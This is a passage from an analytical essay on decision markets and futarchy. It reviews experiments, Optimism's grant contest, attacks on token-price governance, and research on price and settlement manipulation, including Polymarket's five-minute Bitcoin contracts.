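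ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ran a decision market experiment with 96 people at the University of Auckland. Each of two urns was equally likely to be "red", with eight red balls and two blue, or "blue", with the opposite mix. In each group of four, two people saw a ball from the first urn and two saw a ball from the second. The market therefore had to combine evidence from different people, whereas Teschner's traders already knew everything.

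A third of the participants traded in ordinary prediction markets that paid out on both urns. Another third traded in markets that paid out only on the urn with the higher price for "red". For the rest, that urn counted with a probability of 75 per cent and the other with 25 per cent. A correct contract paid $1.33 if it was on the higher-priced urn and $4 if it was on the other. This is essentially Wang and Pfeiffer's contract design.

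Prices moved in the right direction but not far enough. After two red balls were drawn from an urn, the chance that it was a red urn was 94 per cent, but prices settled at around 80. After two blue balls the chance was 6 per cent, but prices settled at around 25. Compared with the ordinary prediction markets, always choosing the higher price increased the average error by 5.4 points, and random choice with scaled pay increased it by 2.6. The theory predicts this order, and only the first increase is statistically significant. But the difference between the two decision markets is well within the range of chance, so the experiment doesn't show that scaling the pay helps.

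When the higher-priced urn always counted, the price of "red" was also about 10 points higher than in the ordinary markets. This design gave traders a reason to inflate the price. Contracts on the lower-priced urn became worthless, with no refund, so someone who held "red" contracts on an urn gained by pushing its price above the other's. With refunds, traders would have had less reason to do this.

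In an earlier laboratory study, reported in *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics*, Forsell (2016) also found that decision markets predicted less well than prediction markets, whatever rules they used. He thinks this is probably because decision markets are more complicated. If he is right, scaled pay could make the problem worse among inexperienced traders, because it gives them one more thing to understand. All three studies gave traders little time to learn and used small sums. They suggest that an organisation whose traders are novices should expect a decision market to be somewhat less accurate than an ordinary prediction market, but they don't show how professionals would trade with thousands of dollars at stake.

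Replacing the manager with a program also leaves out how she reacts to the prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in an experiment that suspecting manipulation led managers to make worse decisions, even when there was none.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism supports a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain and gives grants to projects that build on it. A committee, the Grants Council, normally chooses the recipients. In March 2025 Optimism used a decision market to choose some of them, and *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports the results.

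Traders forecast how much the money deposited with each project would grow over the following 84 days if the project received a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. They could buy "up" tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and "down" tokens if they thought it was too high. Of 22 projects, the five with the highest forecasts won grants. The Grants Council separately ranked the same projects, and its top five were also eligible. Butter, the company that ran the markets, used the average price over the last 24 hours, which made last-minute trades less effective.

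Traders risked no real money. As Optimism announced beforehand, they received play tokens, with more for people who had a record of taking part in its governance, and the most successful would win OP. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), three quarters of the weight went to percentage profit and one quarter to profit in tokens. A contest like this is a poor substitute for a proper scoring rule because someone who loses everything is no worse off than someone who finishes in the middle, which encourages traders to take long shots.

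After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 traders and 5,898 trades. Nearly nine in ten of the traders were new to Optimism's governance. The table below shows the market's seven highest forecasts and the Council's ranking of the same projects.

| Project | Forecast growth in deposits | Grant from the market | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59m | Yes | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48m | Yes | 3 |
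| Balancer & Beets | $47m | Yes | 6 |
| Avantis | $44m | Yes | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | $41.2m | Yes | Outside the top ten |
| Silo | $41.2m | No | 8 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7m | No | 1 |

The growth forecasts for the five winners added up to about $239 million, but a reader's tally on Optimism's forum put their actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing on the official measure. Optimism blames confusion over whether the question was about deposits with Rocket Pool itself or the use of its token elsewhere on the Superchain. The Council made the same mistake when it ranked Rocket Pool second.

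A decision maker who only has to choose among projects can tolerate inflated forecasts if they rank the projects correctly. Deposits with the market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits with the Council's top five. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst. The two lists shared two projects, so the difference depends on only three projects from each. Most of it came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth, so one more point from the Council could have removed most of the difference.

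Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well as the Council. The data are consistent with this, but the Council may have been a weak benchmark. A critic on the forum, writing from the Council's side, said that its members had received little more than a list of names and left some of their votes blank, and suggested comparing the market with a random selection. The organisers replied that the Council had been free to gather information as it usually does. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* includes later feedback repeating the complaint that the exercise turned the Council into a trader without telling it how projects planned to use the money.

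The two methods agreed more than chance would suggest. Seven projects appear in both top tens (Optimism's text gives six), whereas two lists of ten drawn at random from 22 projects would share four or five on average. This may only mean that traders and Council members both recognised the better-known projects.

A larger problem is that the question was about growth, not the effect of the grant, so a project that is already growing quickly will rank high even if the money makes no difference to it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that this matters. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but trends from before the grants appeared to explain the growth once the analysis accounted for earlier deposits. To rank projects by the effect of a grant, the organisers would have needed a second forecast for each project, conditional on it not receiving a grant.

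Optimism suspects that some traders bought tokens to win grants for particular projects, and that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because traders had no real money at stake. It doesn't show that any project did this. Projects had a motive, since their own staff could trade and a small purchase could have decided the last grant, as the forecasts for fifth and sixth place were equal to the nearest $100,000. But high forecasts for every project don't prove manipulation, because overconfident traders could have produced them too. Optimism mainly recommended using real money in a second trial, and expected Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, to try this soon.

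### Does token-price futarchy need a gatekeeper?

Optimism's traders only ranked a fixed list of projects. Crypto organisations that adopt futarchy more fully can use the price of their own token as the measure of success. *Futarchy and Governance*, published by Helius, a company that serves developers on the Solana blockchain, calls MetaDAO the first application of futarchy in practice. This is a vendor's description, and it doesn't establish how well MetaDAO's decisions turned out.

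A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, argues that futarchy is unsafe if anyone can make a proposal. It considers an organisation with two markets in its token, one whose trades count only if the proposal passes and one whose trades count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the price in the first market is at least 2 per cent above the price in the other. If it fails, buyers in the first market get a refund, so a proposer who tries to win approval by buying there and fails loses little more than the cost of submitting the proposal.

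Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for consultancy work that the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth $1.00 if the proposal failed and 98 cents if it passed. To get it passed, he has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02, so he overpays by 4 cents on every token he buys. If holders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them and collects $1 million. He loses money overall only if they sell him more than 25 million. The post argues that many won't sell, because they want to keep their tokens and a 2 per cent loss isn't enough to change their minds.

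This depends on holders being inattentive or unsure. A holder who expected the token to be worth 98 cents could sell at $1.02 and buy it back after the vote, making 4 cents per token. The proposer would also need $10.2 million in cash to buy 10 million tokens. Letting people who hold no tokens bet against the proposal would add sellers, as the post acknowledges, but those sellers would risk trading against a proposer who knows something they don't.

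Vague proposals make this risk worse. In another of the post's examples, a sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a proposal with confidential terms is bad. By selling a million tokens, he would gain $26,000 if the proposal was bad and lose $60,000 if it was good. He would lose $8,400 on average, so he stays out of the market even though he thinks the proposal is probably bad. A contractor can also write a proposal that leaves him free not to do the work, and then do it only if that costs less than buying enough tokens to keep the price up. Both problems have to be fixed outside the market, by rejecting the vague proposal or insisting on an enforceable contract.

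Threats are a different problem because they can lead to harmful decisions even when prices are accurate. Suppose a firm that provides an essential service asks for a $500,000 renewal worth $100,000, and threatens to leave if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the "fail" price to 96.5 cents, below the accurate "pass" price of 99 cents, so the renewal passes. Paying is better than losing the service, but an organisation known never to pay would receive fewer threats. A market that decides one proposal at a time can't commit to never paying.

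The post also describes proposers who exploit decision selection bias by opening the market while good news about their own proposal is still possible. Settling bets only when the choice is made at random would deal with this. For the other attacks, the post recommends reviewers who can reject or penalise proposals. These reviewers would have to be trusted, since they could admit their own bad proposals and block everyone else's. The post leaves open whether a design without reviewers could work, but its author knows of none that handles all the attacks.

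One reader replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical. If an organisation approves a proposal that takes 2 per cent of its value, traders will expect it to approve more such proposals and will value the token much more than 2 per cent lower. He recalled someone who asked Kleros, another crypto organisation, to hire him as a developer when it had no openings and was cutting costs. The salary might have cost holders 1 or 2 per cent, but the reader would have valued the token 5 to 10 per cent lower if the proposal had passed. A drop that large would make it far more expensive to buy approval.

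The author answered that approval doesn't cause most of this later damage. It mainly reveals that the organisation was already easy to exploit, so the discount is a form of decision selection bias. The author conceded that the bias protects the organisation in this case, but noted that settling bets on random choices would remove both the bias and the protection. An organisation that keeps the bias for this reason would still need someone to stop proposers from exploiting it in other ways.

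The argument shows that these attacks are possible, but its examples are invented and it includes no estimate of how often anyone would have the money and opportunity to carry them out. It is strongest where proposers are anonymous and hard to sue, since a company could enforce a contract with a named supplier. In Optimism's contest, the growth team recommended the projects, and the organisers fixed the size of the grant, the dates and the measure of success. These controls ruled out most of the attacks in the post, but they left traders to decide only which five projects on an approved list would receive money.

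## Can a trader who wants one decision push the price to get it?

The consultant in the Ethereum example overpaid for tokens because approval was worth more to him than he lost on them. Any trader with an outside stake in a decision can do the same. He expects to lose money by moving a price away from what he believes, but he comes out ahead if the decision he gets is worth more to him than the loss. He might also try to change the event itself, but this section assumes he can only trade.

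### What a push costs

Suppose a town council will order flood barriers if a market puts the chance of the river passing a certain mark this winter at 70 per cent or more. The true chance is 50 per cent, and the barriers won't affect the water level at the mark. The market uses the logarithmic rule with b at $1,000, ten times the figure in the earlier examples. If a barrier supplier moves the price from 50 to 70 per cent, he wins $336 if the river passes the mark and loses $511 if it doesn't. On average he earns

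0.5 × b × log (0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.5 × b × log (0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.087 × b

or a loss of $87. Small pushes are much cheaper than large ones. Moving the price from 50 to 55 per cent costs about $5 on average, to 60 per cent about $20, and to 90 per cent about $511.

Price manipulation pays when

outside stake × increase in the chance of the wanted decision > expected cost of the push

If the order would earn the supplier a $5,000 profit, a push that costs him $87 is worthwhile even if it raises his chance of getting the order by only two percentage points.

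The council could make the push more expensive by raising b. To deter a supplier who was sure of success, it would need a b of about $57,000, and it could then lose up to about $40,000 to traders. Other traders are a cheaper protection. Someone who knows that the true chance is 50 per cent expects to earn $87 by moving the price back, and the supplier must spend another $87 to push it up again. Ten rounds would cost him $872. But if he waits until just before the close, he may pay only once.

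### Pushing one action up or the other down

The supplier's problem is easier in a decision market, because the market refunds some of his bets. Suppose the manager uses the max rule, the market correctly prices A at 70 per cent and B at 80 per cent, and a recruitment agent earns a fee if she hires A. The agent can put A ahead in three ways. The figures below are expected values with b at $1,000.

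| What the agent does | His pay if nobody responds | His pay if someone restores the honest price and B gets the job | What that person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A to 81% | −$35 | $0 | $0 |
| Lowers B to 69% | $0 | −$31 | +$31 |
| Moves both to about 75%, with A just ahead | −$6 | −$7 | +$7 |

As with steering, lowering B costs him nothing if it works, whereas raising A is a live bet.

Honest traders who correct a manipulated price face the same rules. Someone who moves B back up from 69 to 80 per cent gets paid only because his correction changes the decision. If he raised B only to 69.5, the manager would still hire A and he would get his money back. Correcting an inflated price for A earns nothing, because moving A back to 70 per cent makes the manager hire B and voids the trade, as in Othman and Sandholm's market example. A trader who wants to profit would sell A down only to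 just above 80 per cent, which earns him almost $7, and the manager would still hire the wrong developer.

The third method costs the agent $6, and whoever undoes it can earn only $7, so other traders have little reason to check the developers' records. If his fee is $1,000, the method is worth trying unless he is more than 99 per cent sure that someone will undo it in time.

### Could manipulators make prices more accurate?

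Hanson thinks such worries are mostly mistaken. The commentator Matt Yglesias objected to markets on climate change because coal and oil interests could easily afford to lose money on them if it helped block legislation. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that these manipulators would be good for the markets because other traders expect to win money from them.

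*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which the price depends on the total of all orders and nobody can tell who placed which. Some traders have information and others trade for unrelated reasons. Hanson and Oprea add a trader who wants the price to be near a target of his own, and the other traders are unsure what that target is.

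If everyone expects him to buy about 100 contracts, they allow for those 100 and his average push has no effect. The part of his buying they can't predict acts as noise. Each order is then weaker evidence and moves the price less, so an informed trader can buy more before the price reflects what he knows. That makes information more valuable, so more people gather it. This last step is needed for the price to become more accurate. In the basic version of Kyle's model, extra noise alone leaves the price as accurate as before, because the informed trader increases his bets in proportion.

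The extra effort is worthwhile only if a push is large enough and likely enough. Suppose it costs a trader $50 to find out the river's true chance of passing the mark, and the market price is right unless somebody has pushed it. Correcting a push from 50 to 70 per cent is worth $87, so he will investigate if he thinks the chance of such a push is above about 57 per cent. Correcting a push from 50 to 55 per cent is worth only $5, so he will never investigate to find a push that small.

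According to Hanson, a manipulator who buys once everyone else has placed their orders does raise the price. But the possibility of a manipulator makes prices more accurate on average, because it draws in better-informed opponents. A reader of the post asked how an insider with real news could move a price that a manipulator can't, since nobody can tell them apart. In the model, both can move it, but each order moves it less than it would if manipulators were known to be absent.

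The result depends on several assumptions. The 2004 draft by Hanson and Oprea was titled *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, but the published abstract claims only that more uncertainty about the target "can" increase accuracy. The draft assumes risk-neutral traders, whereas real traders have limited money and limited tolerance for risk. Hanson and Oprea also give the manipulator a preference that changes smoothly with the price, while the barrier supplier cares only whether it reaches 70. Finally, they model an ordinary prediction market, in which a trader who corrects a price always gets his reward. In the hiring market he may get a refund instead, so informed traders have less incentive to correct the price exactly where the manipulation would change the decision.

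### Manipulators in the laboratory

The first experiments supported Hanson. In one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), an asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest knew the second, so together they knew the answer. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew these traders wanted higher prices and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

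In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to guess the asset's value from the market. Manipulators got a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, which was chosen regardless of the true value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than before.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, thought these tests were too easy on the market, because manipulators paid for their own trading losses and, with several active at once, each would have preferred the others to bear the cost. They designed their own experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each saw a private clue, right two times out of three, about which of two events would occur. Observers watched the market and divided 100 units of money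 between the events, earning more the more they put on the right one. In 16 of the 20 rounds of the third session, one manipulator also took part, who knew the answer and held a third of all the cash. He earned money only from what the observers put on the wrong event.

In the two sessions without manipulators, average prices correlated with the best possible estimate from all eight clues at 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Observers with experience of earlier sessions did no better than guessing. Novices did worse, and their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth.

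The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of the rounds in which they were active, although they had no reason to care about it. This counts against the view that losses will discourage manipulation. But it probably helped that they knew the outcome in advance, which the flood barrier supplier does not. The experiment also had only one session of each kind, so part of the difference could come from the particular eight people trading. Prices were imperfect even without manipulators, and often stayed above 50 when the clues clearly favoured the other outcome.

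The balance of unfilled orders still pointed towards the truth because manipulators, who took part in 57 per cent of trades, placed only 22 per cent of the bids and offers. The five observers who earned the most followed this balance, and the five who earned the least followed prices. Rounds with a manipulator also had more trades, about 26 compared with 16 in rounds without one. An observer could use both signs, although Deck and colleagues ask whether a cleverer manipulator would learn to place misleading orders too.

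A manipulator who fails to move the price can still do harm if managers stop trusting it, because they then don't benefit from the extra accuracy Hanson describes. Choo and colleagues found that managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were in the market.

### Pushes in real markets

Politicians and their supporters have tried to move election odds for more than a century, often by betting on their own side. The economists Rhode and Strumpf found that prices usually moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier level. They also ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, placing 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. An attempt to move prices in a market on the 1999 Berlin state election also had only a short-lived effect. In 2004 Wolfers and Zitzewitz summarised the evidence as showing that manipulation had little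 visible effect beyond a brief transition.

In historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which markets to push. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users could then turn their play money into gifts to charity. They bought in some markets until the price had risen by 5 points, pushed the price down by 5 points in others, and left the rest alone. Then they compared average prices in the first two groups.

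| Time after the push | Gap between the two groups | Share of the gap that traders had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the original gap remained after 60 days. The 60-day estimate is the least certain, with a standard error of 1.4 points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

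Prices recovered more in busier markets. After a week, traders had closed 33 per cent of the gap in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17 per cent in the others. They had closed about half the gap in markets with some trading in the day before the push, and about a fifth in the rest. Prices recovered by 47 per cent on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and by 23 per cent on the others, probably because traders could compare the price with another estimate. Several of these differences are only weakly significant, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign the features at random, so something else about these markets may explain the differences.

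Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the pushes lasted partly because traders learn from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50 per cent chance and now sees a price of 55 may wonder what other people know. In their simulations, traders who gave the price full weight didn't correct a push at all. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that a 5-point push was small enough to look plausible and that a much larger one would have made traders suspicious.

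Rasooly and Rozzi studied only markets that would have cost about $2 or less to shift by 5 points. In a market priced at 50 per cent, a trader who reversed such a shift would have expected to make less than ten cents. Traders did not collect most of those rewards. This is consistent with Hanson's account, in which informed traders come when there is money to be won.

A follow-up experiment used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price up or down by 4 points, spending $15.72 on average. Prices again drifted back, but the upward group stayed above the downward group on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the recovery was 43 per cent, against 51 per cent in the first experiment. Even in this experiment, the reward for undoing an average push would have been only about 60 cents, so neither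 experiment shows what happens when a correction is worth thousands of dollars.

A lasting error of a few points changes a decision only if the forecasts for the options are close. It wouldn't have overcome B's 10-point lead in the hiring example. In Optimism's contest, though, the forecasts for fifth and sixth place were nearly equal, and the fifth project got a grant.

The evidence on very large bets is thinner. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and pushed up his odds for a time. Trump won, so the trader may just have had a good estimate. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of case on a computer in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. The bettors get noisy news about public opinion and bet on an election. One of them, the "whale", has a biased view and far more money than the others. The whale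 shifts the price in proportion to its share of the market's money. The distortion fades, but more slowly if other bettors copy the price or are slow to revise their views.

The simulation gives ordinary bettors fresh, unbiased news in every period, and their eventual recovery is largely a result of that assumption. It is more useful as a guide to what prolongs a distortion than to how long a real one would last. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on individual trade sizes or budgets, at least for elections. Such limits would also restrict honest traders who wanted to bet against a whale, and a whale could try to get round them by using several accounts.

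### Paying an expert to ignore his stake

If the decision maker knows who has a stake in the decision and what it is worth, she can try to cancel it. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a company's strategy chief who asks a division head how likely high demand for a new product is. The chief will fund development if the probability is above some threshold, and the division head gains influence if she does.

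Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, the head believes the chance is 40, and he values approval at $5,000. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $1,000, reporting slightly over 50 instead of 40 costs him about $20 on average, so he will lie. Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts from his score whatever the decision is worth to him:

pay = score for the forecast − value to the expert of the decision taken

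If he lies, he gains $5,000 from the approval but loses $5,000 in pay, and his score gets worse. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty at least as good as lying consists of some proper scoring rule minus the value of the decision to the trader. The strategy chief can keep her threshold secret, as long as she promises to subtract the value to him of whichever decision she makes.

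The head might refuse to take part on these terms, because he may think she will approve the product anyway if he says nothing. To ensure he cooperates, she must leave him at least as well off as he would be with his favourite decision. In this example she would pay him his score plus $5,000 for a rejection and his score alone for an approval. This is worth doing only if the advice is worth more to her than his stake. Boutilier concludes that she should look for experts whose interests are small or mostly match her own, or whom she can require to forecast.

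The scheme fails if she doesn't know the stake. Suppose she subtracts $5,000 because she believes the stake is between $4,000 and $6,000, but it is actually $6,000. Approval still leaves the head $1,000 better off, far more than the $20 a lie costs him. Boutilier proves that no rule can guarantee honesty without exact knowledge of the expert's interests, and that using her average estimate doesn't solve the problem. He also shows that if she knows every value to within a range of a given width, the head can gain at most twice that width by lying, or at most the width itself if she always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle.

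A steeper score also narrows the range of beliefs about which the head would lie. With b at $100,000, raising his forecast from 40 to 50 per cent would cost him about $2,000, so he would be honest. He would still lie if he believed the chance was above about 43 per cent, but a wrong choice there costs the strategy chief little because she is close to indifferent between funding and rejecting. Boutilier points out that the payments need to be steep only near the threshold. Here they would be steep everywhere, and she might owe him up to about $69,000 if she scored him against an even forecast.

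Compensation is harder still to use in a market scoring rule, where each trader in effect pays the score of the one before. The next trader may change the decision for which the last one was paid, so he may do better by reporting with his payment in mind than by reporting honestly. If each trader instead pays his predecessor the full value of his position, including his stake, some will find it too expensive to join. Boutilier has the sponsor cover part of the payments, but her bill grows with the number of traders, even if they all have the same interests.

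She would also need to know every trader's stake. A company can make a fair guess about its own division heads' stakes, but in an open market the recruitment agent can trade under another name or not mention his fee.

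## When does it pay to change the outcome or the ruling on it?

The barrier supplier could only move the forecast of the river's level, and he lost money on average each time he did. Someone who controlled a sluice gate upstream could buy contracts on a high river and then raise the river. Changing the event a market pays on in order to win the bet is called outcome manipulation. A trader can also win by influencing the resolution, the ruling on what happened.

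### The profit condition

A trader who holds n one-dollar contracts and raises the event's probability by d gains n × d dollars on average, and he profits if

n × d > cost of the act + expected penalty

Suppose someone who controls a river gate pays $20,000 for 50,000 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the river is high. The price of 40 cents is fair when he buys, but he then opens the gate and raises the chance of a high river to 60 per cent. The contracts are now worth $30,000 on average, a gain of $10,000. If opening the gate costs him $3,000 and he faces a one in ten chance of a $50,000 fine, he is still $2,000 ahead on average. Someone with very little influence over the outcome gains almost nothing this way. A voter who holds 50,000 such contracts on an election, and has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote, gains an average of 5 cents by switching sides.

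He is unlikely to get all 50,000 contracts at 40 cents, because his own buying raises the price. In a logarithmic market he would buy until the price reached 60 cents, paying 50 cents on average, and his gain would fall to $5,000. On an exchange that matches buyers with sellers, he also needs people to sell to him, and they should become reluctant once they suspect the buyer controls the gate. The operator can also cap each trader's bets.

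A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't discourage the trader from raising the river. It pays him for an accurate forecast, and his final price of 60 per cent is accurate because he is about to raise the river.

Raising b makes false prices more expensive for a trader with an outside stake, but it increases the reward for manipulating the outcome in the same proportion. Suppose the manager has already hired B, the market gives the project an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and a colleague can ensure that it finishes late. The colleague can earn $161 by betting on a delay if b is $100, and about $16,100 if b is $10,000.

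### Sabotage in a decision market

A decision market seems to limit this kind of profit. Suppose the manager hasn't hired anyone yet, A's price is 70 per cent and B's is 80, and the colleague could delay B's project but not A's. He wants to sell contracts on B, but if he pushes B's price below A's, the manager hires A and refunds his bets. He has to stop selling just above 70 per cent, which limits his profit to about $41 when b is $100.

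But he can get round the limit by steering the manager's choice. If he first pushes A down to 10 per cent, he can sell B down to 11 per cent and the manager will still hire B. She refunds his bets on A, and he makes about $149 from the delay. Only other traders who restore A's price in time can prevent this.

Random choice with scaled pay removes the profit from steering the decision but raises the stakes after an unlikely draw. Suppose the colleague can delay A's project instead, and his selling moves A's price from 70 to 50 per cent while A has a 5 per cent chance of the job. If the draw selects A, a late finish is worth about $1,700 more to him than an on-time one, compared with $85 in an ordinary market. His average profit before the draw is no higher than in the ordinary market, but he can wait to see who gets the job before deciding whether to cause a delay. If A is selected, he is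 willing to spend or risk twenty times as much to cause one.

### Betting on one's own work

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) ask in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* whether a market would tempt employees to neglect their work. In their model, Alice and Bob work on a project for a fixed number of weeks. Every week, each chooses high or low effort and then reports a forecast of success in a market scoring rule. The chance of success is the share of effort choices over the whole project that are high, weighted by each person's influence.

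If two people have equal influence on a two-week project, one person's hard work for a week adds 25 percentage points to its chance of success. Suppose Alice is one of them and holds 400 contracts that each pay $1 if the project fails. She gains $100 on average by slacking for a week, so she will still work hard if doing so is worth more than $100 to her in pay or reputation.

Di and colleagues prove that, over a suitable range of costs and rewards, the market does not change how hard the two employees work. If hard work brings a net reward, both work hard and forecast honestly. If it brings a net cost, both slack, as they would have without a market, and forecast honestly. But if effort neither costs nor earns them anything, even a small bet can decide what they do, and they may slack and also misreport.

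The result is reassuring for a manager who already rewards good work, but it assumes she notices effort at the end of each week. A real manager may not notice slacking until the project is late, and a clever saboteur will try to make a delay look like bad luck. The main analysis also covers only two traders and two weeks, with an extension to four. Each trader assumes the other considers only the present trade.

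Di and colleagues also describe a remedy from 2009 by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, who proved that some payment schemes never reward undesirable acts. Under their scheme, the sponsor's subsidy grows in proportion to the number of participants. Paying an expert in shares of the project's value has a similar advantage, since the expert never profits from failure.

The US Congress shut down a proposed public project to run markets on terrorism, partly because members worried that terrorists could profit from attacks they carried out themselves. The profit condition suggests that small markets would have added little to terrorists' motives, because n would have been small. There is more reason to worry about large markets on events that one person can easily change.

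### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The best evidence of outcome manipulation at scale comes from such a market. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that paid a dollar if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. A new window opened every five minutes, day and night. The bets settled on the start and end prices from Chainlink, a feed that combines prices from many exchanges.

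A trader could buy "up" contracts and then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push the price over the line. Half of all five-minute moves were smaller than 0.07 per cent, so the price was usually close to the line. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models this strategy and looks for signs of it in 16,073 contracts that ran between the launch and 8 April.

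In the model, a manipulator buys a contract, other people trade Bitcoin, and she places the last Bitcoin order before settlement. Her order can change the result only if earlier purchases and sales were nearly equal. If she holds an "up" contract and the number of earlier orders is odd, her order matters only when sales exceed purchases by one. If the number is even, it matters only when sales and purchases are equal. If a fifth of orders come from people who know where the price is heading, the chance that her order matters is 50 per cent after one earlier order, 29 per cent after five and 15 per cent after fifteen. Dai and colleagues conclude that longer contracts are safer.

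They also find that manipulation makes the Bitcoin price less informative, which seems to contradict Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can improve accuracy. That argument depends on traders gathering more information when there is more to win. In the Bitcoin model, the share of informed traders is fixed, and the manipulator takes the place of someone who might have been informed. A fixed share is probably the more realistic assumption when traders have only seconds to respond.

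The trading records fit the model in several ways. Dai and colleagues studied Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price stayed very close to Chainlink's. After Polymarket launched the contracts, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 per cent, compared with the rest of the window and with the months before the launch. The rise was 3.9 times as large in the 6 per cent of contracts still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. A price move caused by real news would have lasted, but in those contracts about a quarter of the final move disappeared within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

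Dai and colleagues then flagged the 10% of contracts whose final burst of trading was largest relative to the rest of the same window. They compared the underdog's win rate in flagged contracts where the burst went against the favourite with its win rate in unflagged contracts.

| Market's chance for the favourite | Underdog wins after a burst against the favourite | Underdog wins in unflagged contracts |
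|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

Someone who paid 10 cents for an underdog with a 34 per cent chance would more than triple his money on average.

These figures show that late bursts changed results, but not that every burst was meant to. The tenth is an arbitrary cut-off, so 1,613 flagged contracts is not a count of manipulated ones. In contracts where prices gave the favourite at least a 90 per cent chance, 304 bursts went against the favourite and 300 went with it. Dai and colleagues take the 304 as a sign that manipulators often try to overturn near-certain results. But buying Bitcoin to help a side that has almost won earns very little, so the even split also suggests that many of these bursts were unrelated to the contracts.

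Hedging is another possible explanation. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts may buy Bitcoin to protect himself, which would also push the price up. Dai and colleagues reply that a dealer has almost nothing to hedge when a result is nearly certain, yet bursts of trading overturned a third of such results. They add that dealers' exposure grew steadily through the window, while the Bitcoin trading came at the very end. The first argument doesn't apply to evenly priced contracts, where trading rose most and the need to hedge is greatest, so some of that trading may well have been hedging.

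### How much did the manipulators make?

The reported sums differ widely. MGR Online's *กลุ่มทุนลึกลับป่วน Polymarket ปั่นราคาบิทคอยน์ ฟันกำไร 8.2 ล้านดอลลาร์ ก่อนดีลระดมทุน 2 หมื่นล้าน* (2026), a Thai press report, gives $8.2 million. A page from Singapore Management University, where one of the paper's three authors works, gives $1.28 million.

The paper reports that 821 accounts gained $8.2 million before fees in the flagged Polymarket contracts, or about $5,100 per contract. It estimates ordinary traders' losses in those contracts at $7.6 million. The university says that $1.28 million passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders, but it doesn't explain the calculation, and the sum matches none of the paper's totals for any group of traders. The $8.2 million is therefore better documented, though it still needs careful interpretation.

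The manipulators' average gain of $5,100 leaves out anything they lost by trading Bitcoin. Binance's records don't identify traders, so nobody can match a burst of trading there to an account on Polymarket. MGR Online says that manipulators accepted losses of tens of thousands of dollars on their Bitcoin trades to win much more. If the strategy was profitable, losses of that size can't have been typical, because they are much larger than the average gain.

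Dai and colleagues also chose the 821 accounts by their profits. An account qualified if it traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 on them. They stress that the group made about $8.2 million in flagged contracts and only $90,000 in all the others. But picking the biggest winners from a random tenth of contracts would also produce a group that did very well there and not especially well elsewhere. A fairer test would choose the accounts on one set of flagged contracts and measure their profits on another. The changes in who won are stronger evidence than the profits, because they flagged contracts without looking at the results.

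### Longer contracts and average prices

The pattern is much weaker for the fifteen-minute contracts, which began in October 2025 and settled on the same Chainlink price. They raised trading in the last ten seconds by about 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the five-minute contracts, and the price didn't bounce back afterwards. They were the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short cryptocurrency contracts at the time, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference.

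The longer window may not be the whole explanation either. If Bitcoin's price moves at random, tripling the length of a contract makes a near tie only about 42 per cent less likely. Traders may have learned the trick after the fifteen-minute contracts began, or may have preferred a contract that ran three times as often.

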